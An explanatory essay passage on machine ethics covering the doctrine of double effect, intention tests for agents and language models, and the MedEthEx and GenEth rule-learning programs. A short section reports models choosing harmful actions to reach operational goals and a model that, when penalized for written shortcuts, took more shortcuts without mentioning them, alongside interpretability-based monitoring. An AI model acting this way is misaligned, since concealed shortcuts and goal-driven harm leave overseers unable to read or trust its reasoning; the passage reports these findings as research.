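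They apply this to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places adapted, so it did intend to get the coin. An engineer could test the dog-killing car the same way by putting it in a simulator where the person is safe whatever the car does and seeing whether it still steers at the dog.

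Language models are harder to test because the experimenter has to guarantee an outcome by adding words to the prompt. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user medical help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations: the model may not have recognized what the French text was for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

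### Language models on trolley cases

Researchers can ask a language model for a verdict without first settling what it intends. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) calls the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases the clearest evidence that the models reproduce the structure of human moral judgment. The five newer models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* were less uniform, agreeing about the switch but not about the footbridge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected pushing the person because doing so "uses them as a mere means to an end", which is close to the means condition.

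A model could also reject the push because it involves shoving someone. The 2025 analysis of eight models favours this explanation, attributing the contrast to what the models have learned about how people describe the moral importance of personal force. The two standard cases differ both in physical contact and in whether the death is a means, so comparing them can't show which difference a model responds to.

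Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty on a larger scale in *CORDA*. They gave 90 dilemmas to ten models, none with more than 26 billion parameters. When given no moral rules to follow, nine of the ten prioritized avoiding direct personal harm over reducing total harm. The researchers then told each model which moral rules to follow and in what order. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 out of 1 when the order began with avoiding direct harm, and between 0.72 and 0.93 when they were required only to minimize harm, though the researchers warn that scores for different orders are not directly comparable. In the footbridge case, their rule against "direct physical harm" also forbids the push, but without any reference to means. They also score a refusal to answer as a decision to do nothing, so a model that refuses to discuss the footbridge case gets the same score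 as one that decides against pushing.

To isolate the means condition, an experimenter has to vary it while holding everything else constant. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) describes doing this with causal templates. In one template, the act causes the harm, which causes the good result, while in the other the act causes the harm and the good result separately. GPT-4 wrote the stories, but it could not reliably distinguish means from side effects, so the researchers had to generate the two causal structures in separate steps.

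Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, automated this kind of control. Their generator independently varies whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the agent benefits. This gives eight versions of each dilemma and 84,240 samples in total. They tested six vision-language models, and their main results concern other parts of moral judgment, including proportionality. With text alone, the probability that LLaMA-3.2-90B would act rose from 0.1 when acting sacrificed ten lives to save one, to 0.6 when it sacrificed one to save ten. With the same dilemmas shown as pictures, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of the numbers. A robot whose model behaved like this would fail the proportionality condition even if it distinguished means from side effects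 perfectly.

The reasons that models give are also unstable. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) covers more than 600 trolley scenarios and reports that advanced models appealed more to duties when the two options were balanced and more to consequences when they were not. A model that mentions "mere means" in one case may therefore drop the idea when the numbers change. Wording can also affect a model's answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) describes a control in which researchers put each version of a dilemma to a model 100 times and include a version where "yes" means leaving the lever alone. A model that merely tends to say yes would look utilitarian when "yes" means pulling the lever, but not when it means leaving it alone.

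A model's moral verdicts can be a poor guide to what it will do. In *ManagerBench* (2025), many models chose harmful actions to achieve their operational goals, even though they rated the harmfulness of the options roughly as people did.

### How much an engineer can read today

An engineer who wants to meet the gray-box requirement with a language model could start with the reasoning the model writes before it acts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

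The alternative is to look inside the network. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools. Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Neither method lets an engineer state what a model intends at any given moment, so today's models don't meet the requirement. This gap is dangerous when combined with Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's condition F3b. An agent passes F3b whenever the program fails to prove that the agent has a bad intention, so a system passes more easily when its intentions are harder for an engineer to read.

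People's judgments of intention are not a neutral substitute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. They may say that someone who diverts a trolley onto a worker to spare a rare wildflower intended the death, but that someone who does so to save five people only foresaw it, even though the death plays the same causal role in both cases. A detector of intentions trained on such labels would partly detect disapproval, so anyone who used it to apply the doctrine would be deriving one moral judgment from another.

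### Whether an act's permissibility depends on intention

Some philosophers think that an agent deciding what to do does not need this information. Thomson and T. M. Scanlon argue that intentions matter for judging the agent but generally do not affect whether the act is permissible. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, defends the doctrine but thinks such criticism has probably made it a minority position among moral philosophers.

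McMahan presents Thomson's argument using two pilots who are each about to bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. One wants to destroy the facility. The other wants an explosion large enough to kill the children and terrify the enemy into surrender. Their movements and the immediate effects are identical. Suppose a pilot asks in advance whether he may drop the bombs, and we reply that it depends on what he would be intending. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson writes. She thinks the pilot should consider the facts about the raid rather than his own intentions.

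Scanlon explains that people can use a moral principle to decide what to do or to criticize how someone else decided, and he thinks intentions usually belong to the second use. He argues that permissibility concerns only "alternatives between which an agent can choose" (quoted in Cavanaugh, 2014, *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*), and people cannot choose what they see as a reason. He imagines a woman who hates a man but saves him, only because his death would enrich her political opponent. She can't make herself care about the man, so if her motive made the rescue impermissible, she would have to let him die.

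McMahan replies that the doctrine rules out only wrongful reasons and does not demand admirable ones. Wanting to limit an opponent's campaign funds is not wrongful, so the doctrine permits the rescue. He also thinks Scanlon's view of choice excuses too much. Suppose someone could save a life by making a trivial sacrifice, but cares nothing for the victim and would gain nothing. The only reason to help is the victim's need, which this person does not see as a reason. If nobody can choose to act on a reason they don't see, this person cannot choose the rescue, and letting the victim die would not be wrong.

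Cavanaugh objects that Scanlon tailors the rule for acts to a defective agent. Defenders of double effect address people who can act for the right reasons, and they mostly discuss acts nobody is obliged to perform, such as a raid, rather than obligatory rescues.

Holton (2017) argues in *We don't torture* that agents sometimes do need to examine their own intentions. People under temptation invent reasons why their case is exceptional, so they do better to rely on earlier resolutions, such as one not to torture. To know whether they are keeping a resolution, they have to know what they are now trying to do. Holton admits that this argument alone doesn't re-establish the doctrine, since it concerns how people reach good decisions and not what makes an act right.

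If Thomson and Scanlon are right, a program can drop the intention conditions and choose using only facts about the world, though it could keep a causal test of means. For the matched bombers, HERA's means condition would yield the same verdict for both pilots, because if destroying the facility would win the war without the children's deaths, the deaths are not needed in either raid. The gray-box requirement would no longer cover intentions, and both cars would be permitted to hit the dog. An engineer who discovered the dog-killing car's preferences would still have good reason to retrain it.

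If the defenders are right, the program has to check each act together with the goal it serves. It can do this before acting, using Ward and colleagues' definition to calculate what it would intend if it chose a given option. Thomson finds roughly this kind of check very odd in a pilot. A planner can also replace a wrongful goal with an acceptable one and see whether the same act serves it, but an agent with fixed utilities cannot change its goals, just as Scanlon says that people cannot choose their reasons. Once the dog-killing car's preferences are set, it always intends to kill the dog when it hits it. F3b then forbids hitting the dog, and hitting the person does more harm, so the car may have no permissible option.

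McMahan's discussion of a military commander suggests a way to avoid this problem. The commander needs the facility destroyed and can send either an incompetent pilot with good intentions or a skilled one who wants to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot will act impermissibly, because people are mainly responsible for their own intentions. Similarly, a separate safety controller could let the car hit the dog even if the car has the wrong intentions.

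The two views would lead a program to act differently mainly when doing nothing is an option. If a program whose goal was to kill civilians were told to carry out a raid that it was free to decline, it would refuse if it had F3b. Without F3b, it would go ahead as long as the raid passed the remaining tests.

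## How the description of a case settles the verdict

A program that checks an act against the doctrine of double effect works from a modeller's description of the case. It can apply every condition correctly and still return a verdict that the modeller unknowingly built into the description. Different programs can also return the same verdict for different reasons, as they do in the footbridge case.

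### What a push is worth

In Lindner and colleagues' planning model, the push fails both the means condition and the condition on the nature of the act, because they give pushing a utility of −1. In Berreby and colleagues' program, pushing is neutral and fails only the rule for means and intention. Berreby and colleagues agree that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong, but they think that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, is not wrong in itself.

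The push counts as neutral because their list of rights contains only staying alive, and the push itself only changes where the man is. If they added a right not to be shoved, and made pushing violate it, the push would fail the first condition too. Thomson's view that toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights would support that addition.

Giving pushing a value of −1 would also forbid pushing a man out of the trolley's way, because the first condition doesn't depend on an act's consequences. Lindner and colleagues deliberately don't require an act's value to match the values of its effects, and leave any such consistency to the modeller. To permit the rescue, the modeller has to give pushing a different value in that model, and so has to judge the case before running the program.

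Changing the value of the push from −1 to 0 does not change the verdict in their footbridge model, because the push still fails the means condition. But it fails that condition because the model uses a single fact for both the man's being on the track and his being dead. If the modeller uses separate facts, the program can remove the death and rerun the plan, and the man's body still stops the trolley and the five survive, so his death counts as a side effect.

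| Value of pushing | One fact for body and death | Separate facts |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Forbidden: bad act, bad means | Forbidden: bad act |
| 0 | Forbidden: bad means | Permitted |

Neither change alters the verdict by itself, but together they make the push permissible. In Berreby and colleagues' program, one change would be enough, because pushing is already classed as neutral. The program represents the crash as a single event that stops the trolley and kills the person it hits. If a modeller split this into a collision and a death that follows, the event that saves the five would no longer be the one that kills someone.

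### The bomber who needs only the appearance of death

Separating the body from the death lets the bystander use the potholers' excuse. According to Delaney's (2006) *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett made a similar argument about the terror bomber. Bennett argued that the bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be inoperative only long enough for the enemy to believe they are dead and give up. Their actual deaths add nothing to the plan, so they might be a side effect.

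Pereira and Saptawijaya's bombing program cannot express this argument, because it ties the enemy's terror directly to the killings. A modeller can express it by splitting the killings into two variables, `Dead` and `SeemDead`. The result then depends on what causes `SeemDead`.

| | Appearance caused by the bombs | Appearance caused by the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | `Dead := Bomb` | `Dead := Bomb` |
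| Appearance | `SeemDead := Bomb` | `SeemDead := Dead` |
| End of the war | `WarEnds := SeemDead` | `WarEnds := SeemDead` |
| `WarEnds` if `Dead` is set to 0 and `Bomb` stays at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The deaths are | A side effect | A means |

The left-hand column gives Bennett's argument and the right-hand column gives Delaney's reply. Delaney points out that something has to produce the convincing scene. The bomber could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs but chose to kill people, and their deaths make them look dead. This seems right for an ordinary raid, so if the modeller gets the causes right, splitting the variable does not excuse the bomber.

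Delaney concedes that the reply fails in a case devised by Mark Johnston. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and will surrender if they have. The left-hand equations are correct in this case, because the screens respond to the explosions and the deaths contribute nothing to the surrender. A program with a perfect causal model would find no bad means, yet the attack still looks like terror bombing. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, warns that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if only what the agent strictly needs counts as an intended means.

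A modeller can also split one event into two variables by describing it at two levels of detail. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a magnate instructs a man to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo. The man shoots the zookeeper and pleads that he intended only to kill a mammal. If `MammalKilled` and `HumanKilled` are separate variables, a program can delete `HumanKilled` and still count the instructions as followed, although there was only one killing.

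### Telling a program which effects are too close

Gilbert Harman suggested a rule to Delaney for Johnston's case. Under this rule, an agent who does something to make people appear dead, and foresees that it will kill them, counts as intending their deaths. A programmer could implement this by linking each appearance to the fact it imitates. But the rule would not help with the footbridge case, where the bystander needs a body on the track, not an appearance. Delaney rejects the rule because it saves the doctrine by changing what "intention" means.

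His own proposal develops Foot's idea of closeness. If two effects are close enough, a rational agent cannot intend one without intending the other. He adds to the doctrine the condition that the means must not be tightly linked to the bad effect. A program would need a list of close pairs, such as `close(Explosion, Dead)`, and a rule forbidding any plan in which a means is close to a harm.

The program could not derive this list from the causal graph. Delaney assumes that the tactical bomber has practically no chance of destroying the weapons store without killing civilians. If effects counted as close whenever one was certain to follow the other, the rule would forbid both raids. If they counted as close only when it was logically impossible to have one without the other, the rule would forbid hardly anything. Bennett later suggested asking whether an ordinary person could conceive of having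 one without the other. We can imagine bombs accurate enough to spare the civilians, but we can't imagine a way to turn ashes back into people. A program using this test would have to judge what people can imagine, and Delaney finds the test hard to apply to new cases.

Delaney also counts some harms as intended because of how the agent aims. Suppose a pilot's guidance system finds hidden weapons by tracking the civilians near them. Delaney thinks this pilot intends to kill the civilians, even though their deaths are useless to him and no more certain than in an ordinary tactical raid. A program would therefore need information about what the pilot is aiming at as well as what the bombs will do.

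Delaney admits that closeness remains vague, which leaves room for what he calls "backsolving". A modeller could decide which acts to forbid, then mark effects as close until the program forbids them. The program's verdicts would then add nothing to the modeller's own. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, rejects closeness as the criterion and relies on people's ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. A programmer would have to supply that understanding, and people's moral views may already influence which acts they call killing.

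Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the problem by asking how the agent uses the victims. His version of the doctrine counts against deliberately involving people in something that harms them so that their involvement furthers the agent's purpose, even if the agent does not intend the harm. Quinn thinks such choices treat the victims as available for the agent's purposes.

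To apply this, a program must represent individual people, which HERA does not do, and record whom each event involves. It can then look for an event that involves a person, serves the agent's goal and contributes to that person's harm. In the footbridge model with separate facts, the man's being on the track meets all three conditions whether or not his death is a means. In the switch case, nothing that happens to the worker helps to save the five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn allows such involvement but requires a larger benefit to justify it, so the programmer would have to decide how much larger the benefit must be.

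Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that the problem of closeness returns in deciding what the agent involves the victim in. In their example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse with a false story about music there. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and foresees that one will kill Sam, and one does. Sam's trip serves Jack's purpose and leads to Sam's death, so Quinn's account groups Jack with the terror bomber. Fischer and colleagues think Jack's motives are more like those of the tactical bomber, who also has no use for his victims' deaths.

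Quinn could reply that only Sam's absence from the library serves Jack, and that the absence did not kill him. But then the terror bomber could say that only the civilians' appearing dead serves the plan, and that appearing dead did not kill them. A programmer could represent Sam's leaving and his driving away as one variable or two. Quinn's account removes the need to list close effects, but the modeller still has to decide how finely to divide events. A more recent survey, *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, concludes that the strongest form of the objection remains unsolved.

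### The drone that may not sacrifice itself

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, designed a dilemma in which such choices are easy to find. An allied drone has orders to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an important ammunition factory, but the launcher first fires a missile at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

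| Principle | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Duty | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how the program compares harms and benefits |

The duty verdicts come directly from an assumption that both decisions are good. The utilitarian verdicts come from ranking every fact about people above every fact about goods, whatever the size of the harm. Without that ranking, the program cannot choose between the options.

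Double effect forbids blocking the missile because Bonnemains and colleagues classify the drone's destruction as bad and as the means of saving the civilians. They present this as a limit of the doctrine, asking whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. But the modeller could make the sacrifice permissible by classifying the loss of a drone as neutral, or by separating the interception from the destruction. The civilians are safe because the missile hits the drone, and they would be just as safe if the drone survived.

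Traditional defenders of the doctrine make the same separation for a soldier who throws himself on a grenade, saying that he intends to shield the others and only foresees his own death. Dividing an event in two gives a sensible answer for the drone but a bad one for the pushed man, so banning such divisions would not solve the problem of closeness.

The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how the program compares a set of harms with a set of benefits. Bonnemains and colleagues try two methods:

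- Each bad fact must have some good fact of at least roughly equal importance. They assume that the factory's safety is important enough to match the harm to the civilians, so destroying the launcher passes.
- Each good fact must be at least roughly as important as some bad fact. The drone's survival is less important than the harm to the civilians, so destroying the launcher fails and the drone has no permissible option.

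Both methods have odd consequences. Under the first, a single important benefit can justify any number of separate harms. Under the second, an extra benefit can make an act impermissible. If the modeller listed only the factory's safety as a benefit, destroying the launcher would be permissible, but adding the drone's survival makes it impermissible.

The modeller also decides what counts as an option. Suppose the drone could hover and do nothing. The missile would still harm the civilians, so compared with hovering, destroying the launcher does not harm them. A program that counts only the harms an act causes could therefore leave out the harm to the civilians. Compared with blocking the missile, however, destroying the launcher does harm them, because blocking it would have kept them safe. In the footbridge case, Bonnemains and colleagues count the five deaths as a consequence of doing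 nothing, and their version of double effect forbids both options. HERA, by contrast, attributes no consequences to doing nothing.

Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge most of these choices and argue that formal models make it easier to see where subjective judgments enter. Their model supports this, since a reader can point to the line that ranks people above goods and ask what happens without it, which is harder to do with an intuitive verdict.

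### What counts as harm

A designer who tells a robot simply to do no harm still has to make these judgments. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, explain why this rule also needs a detailed description of the robot's world. The designer has to specify which harms the robot is responsible for. A care robot that can't climb stairs can't prevent an accident on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it detects one. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient causes the resulting infection, because it had taken on the operation. If the modeller described leaving the sponge as refraining from removing it, HERA would attribute no harm to the robot.

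The robot also needs a catalogue of possible harms, including emotional harms and injuries to dignity. One of the paper's authors is developing one that treats danger as a relation between an object and a particular person's vulnerabilities, so the same object can be dangerous to one person and safe for another.

Even with such a catalogue, the robot has to identify which harms matter in context. If a modeller gives a surgical incision a utility of −1, HERA's means condition forbids the operation, because the incision is a means to the patient's recovery. Hutler and colleagues think a surgical robot should treat a proper incision as no harm and a flawed one as a harm. Setting the incision's utility to 0 permits the operation, but it also removes the incision from the proportionality calculation. The program would then permit a large incision for a very small benefit.

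### Checks a modeller can run

A modeller can test how much a verdict depends on such choices by changing the description and rerunning the program. The switch case in Lindner and colleagues' planning model is one example.

One feature of a description is its grain, meaning how finely it divides events. If the modeller treats the trolley hitting the worker and his death as separate events, the program still permits throwing the switch, because neither event helps to save the five.

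Changing the utilities can change the verdict. The five survivors are worth 5 in total, so double effect permits throwing the switch as long as the worker's death counts for less than 5. The verdict is less stable if the modeller moves the zero point. If each death is worth −1 and each survival 0, instead of −1 and +1, throwing the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. The order of the outcomes is the same, so a utilitarian would still throw the switch. But double effect now forbids it, because the survival of the five no longer counts as good and the total is below zero.

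The next check is to change the default and the other options. Like HERA, the program would still permit killing the worker if the modeller added a harmless second lever. The verdict stays the same only because the formula does not include alternatives, so a stable verdict may still be wrong.

The modeller should also try combinations of changes, since changing one thing at a time would have missed the description that permits the push. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 descriptions, which is manageable for small models. A useful report would give the smallest change that reverses each verdict. For the push, that change is to give pushing a neutral value and represent the man's body and his death as separate facts.

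Someone still has to decide which descriptions are reasonable, and a modeller who already knows the verdicts could choose the descriptions that give the desired result. Fixing the list before running the program, with help from people who know the work, is safer. Hutler and colleagues recommend that nurses and surgical assistants help design surgical robots. They also want robots to recognize when to hand a decision to a person, and a verdict that changes between reasonable descriptions seems a good reason to do so. The drone would have this reason to consult a person, but with a missile already in the air there may not be time.

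## Inducing an explicit rule from experts' verdicts

Every program described so far applies a hand-written rule to a hand-written description of a case. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson still described the cases by hand but had a program find the rule. The program takes a few cases on which ethicists agree and searches for a general rule that gives the same verdicts.

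Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe their first program, JEREMY, in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. It implements a version of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and does no learning. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure an action will bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely this is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. The team moved on from this approach because most ethicists reject a theory that would permit killing one person to save five.

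The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, doing good and not causing harm. A prima facie duty holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is weightier and told people to use their intuition. According to Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons took the idea for a procedure from John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium". Rawls proposed generalizing from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalization on further cases, and repeating this until principle and intuition agree.

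Their method has five steps:

1. The team chooses a dilemma, its options and the duties that bear on it.
2. Someone scores each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction.
3. The program subtracts one option's scores from the other's.
4. Ethicists say which option is preferable. The preferable option's scores minus the other's become a positive example, and the same subtraction reversed becomes a negative one.
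5. Inductive logic programming generalizes from these examples to a rule.

### Four patients

The team first applied this in MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers when a competent adult has refused a treatment. The worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

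The refusal may lead to no harm, some harm or severe harm. The treatment may improve the patient's quality of life not at all, somewhat or significantly. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not, depending on whether the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. MedEthEx learned from four of the 18 possible combinations (3 × 3 × 2). The scores below are in the order harm, good, autonomy.

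| Patient | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Preferable option minus the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Refuses medicine for the symptoms of a virus because of false rumours about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Has incurable cancer, is convinced he doesn't, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
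| Refuses safe surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, probably because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

The learned rule has four clauses, one for each training case. An option is preferable if its differences meet all the lower bounds in at least one clause.

| Clause learned from | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The religious patient | Any | Any | At least 3 |
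| The patient with a virus | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 |
| The cancer patient | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 |
| The patient with the growth | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 |

In words, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a significant improvement in quality of life. Otherwise the worker should accept it.

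Suppose a new patient misreads the leaflet and so refuses a drug that would prevent a stroke but not make him feel any better. Trying again scores (+2, 0, −1) and accepting scores (−2, 0, +1). The difference in favour of trying again is (4, 0, −2), which meets the bounds learned from the cancer patient. The difference in favour of accepting is (−4, 0, 2), which fails every clause. MedEthEx would therefore advise trying again. If the same patient had understood the leaflet and still refused, accepting would score +2 on autonomy. The difference in its favour would then be (−4, 0, 3), and the clause learned from the religious patient would apply.

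The clauses give exactly one answer for each of the 18 combinations. Four cases are enough largely because a clause can contain only lower bounds, so a preferable option stays preferable if it does better on any duty. If accepting the refusal is right for the religious patient, who faces severe harm and a great loss, it must also be right for every fully autonomous patient who faces less. This reasoning and the four verdicts settle 16 of the 18 combinations. In the other two, the refusal is not fully autonomous and leads to harm, but the treatment would not have improved the patient's life. The stroke patient's case is one of these.

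MedEthEx can give an answer in the stroke case only because it drops every bound not needed to exclude the negative examples. A clause requiring both harm and a lost improvement would fit the four training cases just as well, but the program could then give no advice on the stroke case. Anderson and colleagues admit that extending a clause beyond its training cases in this way can be "somewhat speculative", and they expect to correct a clause when a new case contradicts it.

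### Why not use weights

A simpler program would give each duty a weight and pick the option with the highest weighted total. Anderson and colleagues rejected this as not expressive enough, and two of the training cases show why. Let *h*, *g* and *a* be positive weights for harm, good and autonomy. The verdict on the religious patient requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*g*, so *h* + *g* must be less than 0.75*a*. The verdict on the cancer patient requires 2*h* + 2*g* > 2*a*, so *h* + *g* must also be greater than *a*, which is impossible when the weights are positive.

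However, this result depends on the scale. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than accepting any other refusal. If it scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would reproduce all 18 answers. The team showed that weights fail on its chosen scale, but this doesn't prove that duties cannot be weighed.

### What the team decided before any learning

Before the learning began, the team chose the scale, the dilemma and its two options. They left out justice, a fourth duty in the textbook they were following, and decided that rules would consist of lower bounds. They also chose to use the verdicts of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the project's own ethicist, whose views they took to reflect a general consensus.

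The team, not the program, also had to score every case, and much of the moral disagreement is probably about the scores. The team counted the religious patient's refusal as fully autonomous and the cancer patient's as not. If an ethicist thought that the religious belief was an irrational constraint, accepting the refusal would score +1 on autonomy instead of +2. Under the existing rule, the worker should then try again to change the man's mind, which would mean challenging his faith.

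### From advice to action

MedEthEx leaves the decision to a health worker. A second program, EthEl, acts on its own principle. It reminds elderly patients to take their medicine, and must weigh the medicine's benefit and the harm of missing it against the patient's right to be left alone. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, present this kind of work as evidence that a machine can extract a principle from correct judgments and then follow it, at least in a limited domain. In *Scientific American*, they describe a robot that uses such a principle to decide how often to remind a patient and when to tell an overseer, such as a doctor, that the patient is refusing.

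The choice between reminding and waiting changes over time, even though the rule stays the same. Just after a missed dose, waiting does no harm and scores 0 on the duty to avoid it. Some hours later waiting might score −1, then −2, and at some point the difference between the scores for reminding and waiting satisfies a clause of the rule that favours another reminder.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, extended the approach with an eldercare robot, in simulation and in hardware. Because such a robot has more than two options, such as recharging, looking for tasks or talking to the patient, it uses the learned rule to compare them in pairs and sort them from best to worst.

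Sorting works only if the preferences never form a cycle, which lower-bound clauses do not guarantee. For example, three invented actions could have these scores for harm, good and autonomy: A (−2, 0, +2), B (+2, 0, −1) and C (0, 0, +1). Under the MedEthEx clauses, A is preferable to B, B to C, and C to A. This problem never arises in MedEthEx, which compares only two options, but an engineer who reuses an induced rule in a robot should check for it.

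### Finding the features in dialogue

The Andersons' next program, GenEth, required fewer decisions in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, call it a general ethical dilemma analyzer. It starts without any duties or scales. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter in it, and says which option is preferable. GenEth infers a duty to maximize or minimize each feature and adds new features as later cases require.

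GenEth starts with a rule that covers every example, positive and negative. It raises the rule's lower bounds until the rule covers no negative examples. If this also excludes a positive example, GenEth adds another clause for that example and repeats the process.

Their example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. The ethicist says that the car should leave the driver in control, and names three relevant features: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Only autonomy differs between the options, so GenEth's first rule is that the difference in autonomy must be at least −1. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The rule now needs two clauses, so that an option is preferable if it is better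 for staying in lane, or if it is no worse for either staying in lane or autonomy.

The third driver is speeding to a hospital and should keep control. The ethicist adds two features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people, but the existing rule already covers the case. In the fourth, the driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. The ethicist needs a wider scale for collisions and harm, from −2 to +2 instead of −1 to +1. After two more cases, a driver far over the speed limit for no good reason and one about to hit a pedestrian without braking, the rule has five clauses. An option is preferable if it does at least one of these:

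- it is better for staying in lane;
- it is better for preventing collisions;
- it is better for preventing imminent harm;
- it is better for keeping to the speed limit and no worse for preventing harm;
- it is no worse for staying in lane, autonomy, speed or preventing harm.

The clause about speed goes well beyond the case it came from. The ethicist judged only a driver who was greatly exceeding the limit, with scores of −2 for leaving the driver in control and +2 for taking over. If mild speeding scores −1 and +1, the difference is 2 and the clause still applies, so the car would take over from a driver slightly over the limit. If ethicists object, adding one more case would correct the rule, but only if someone thinks of that case.

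GenEth also checks for contradictions. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, no rule based on those scores can fit both. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist has to add a feature or widen a scale until the cases' scores differ.

The trolley cases would trigger this check. Suppose an ethicist enters only the numbers of lives saved and lost, and prefers throwing the switch to doing nothing but doing nothing to pushing the man. The two cases then have identical scores but opposite verdicts. Either "uses a harm as a means" or "lays hands on the victim" could serve as the missing feature, so the ethicist has to supply the distinction that the doctrine of double effect was meant to explain.

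Anderson and Anderson prefer this kind of learning partly because an engineer can trace each clause to the cases that produced it and use those cases to justify a decision. They report that a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, covered fewer new cases when trained on the same driving examples.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth's rules by comparing them with the answers of five ethicists, in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions repeated training cases and the rest were new. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched GenEth's.

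One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed with it three, three, four and seven times. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85%.

The overall agreement figure combines questions that repeated training cases with new ones. GenEth's rules fit their training cases by construction, so an outside ethicist who agrees with them on those cases is agreeing with the verdicts that went into the program. Only the new questions test whether the rule generalizes well.

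All five ethicists agreed with GenEth on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. Anderson and Anderson take this as a sign of consensus. Most of the disagreement was about refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx addressed. In 2006 the team had chosen biomedical ethics partly because its experts agreed more than those in other areas of applied ethics. Anderson and Anderson say that people are unlikely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine anyway.

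They also expect a better score if they reword the questions to make the ethically relevant features clearer. Rewording might remove real misunderstandings, but it would also direct the ethicists to the features that GenEth uses, making their answers a less independent check.

### Learning rules with exceptions

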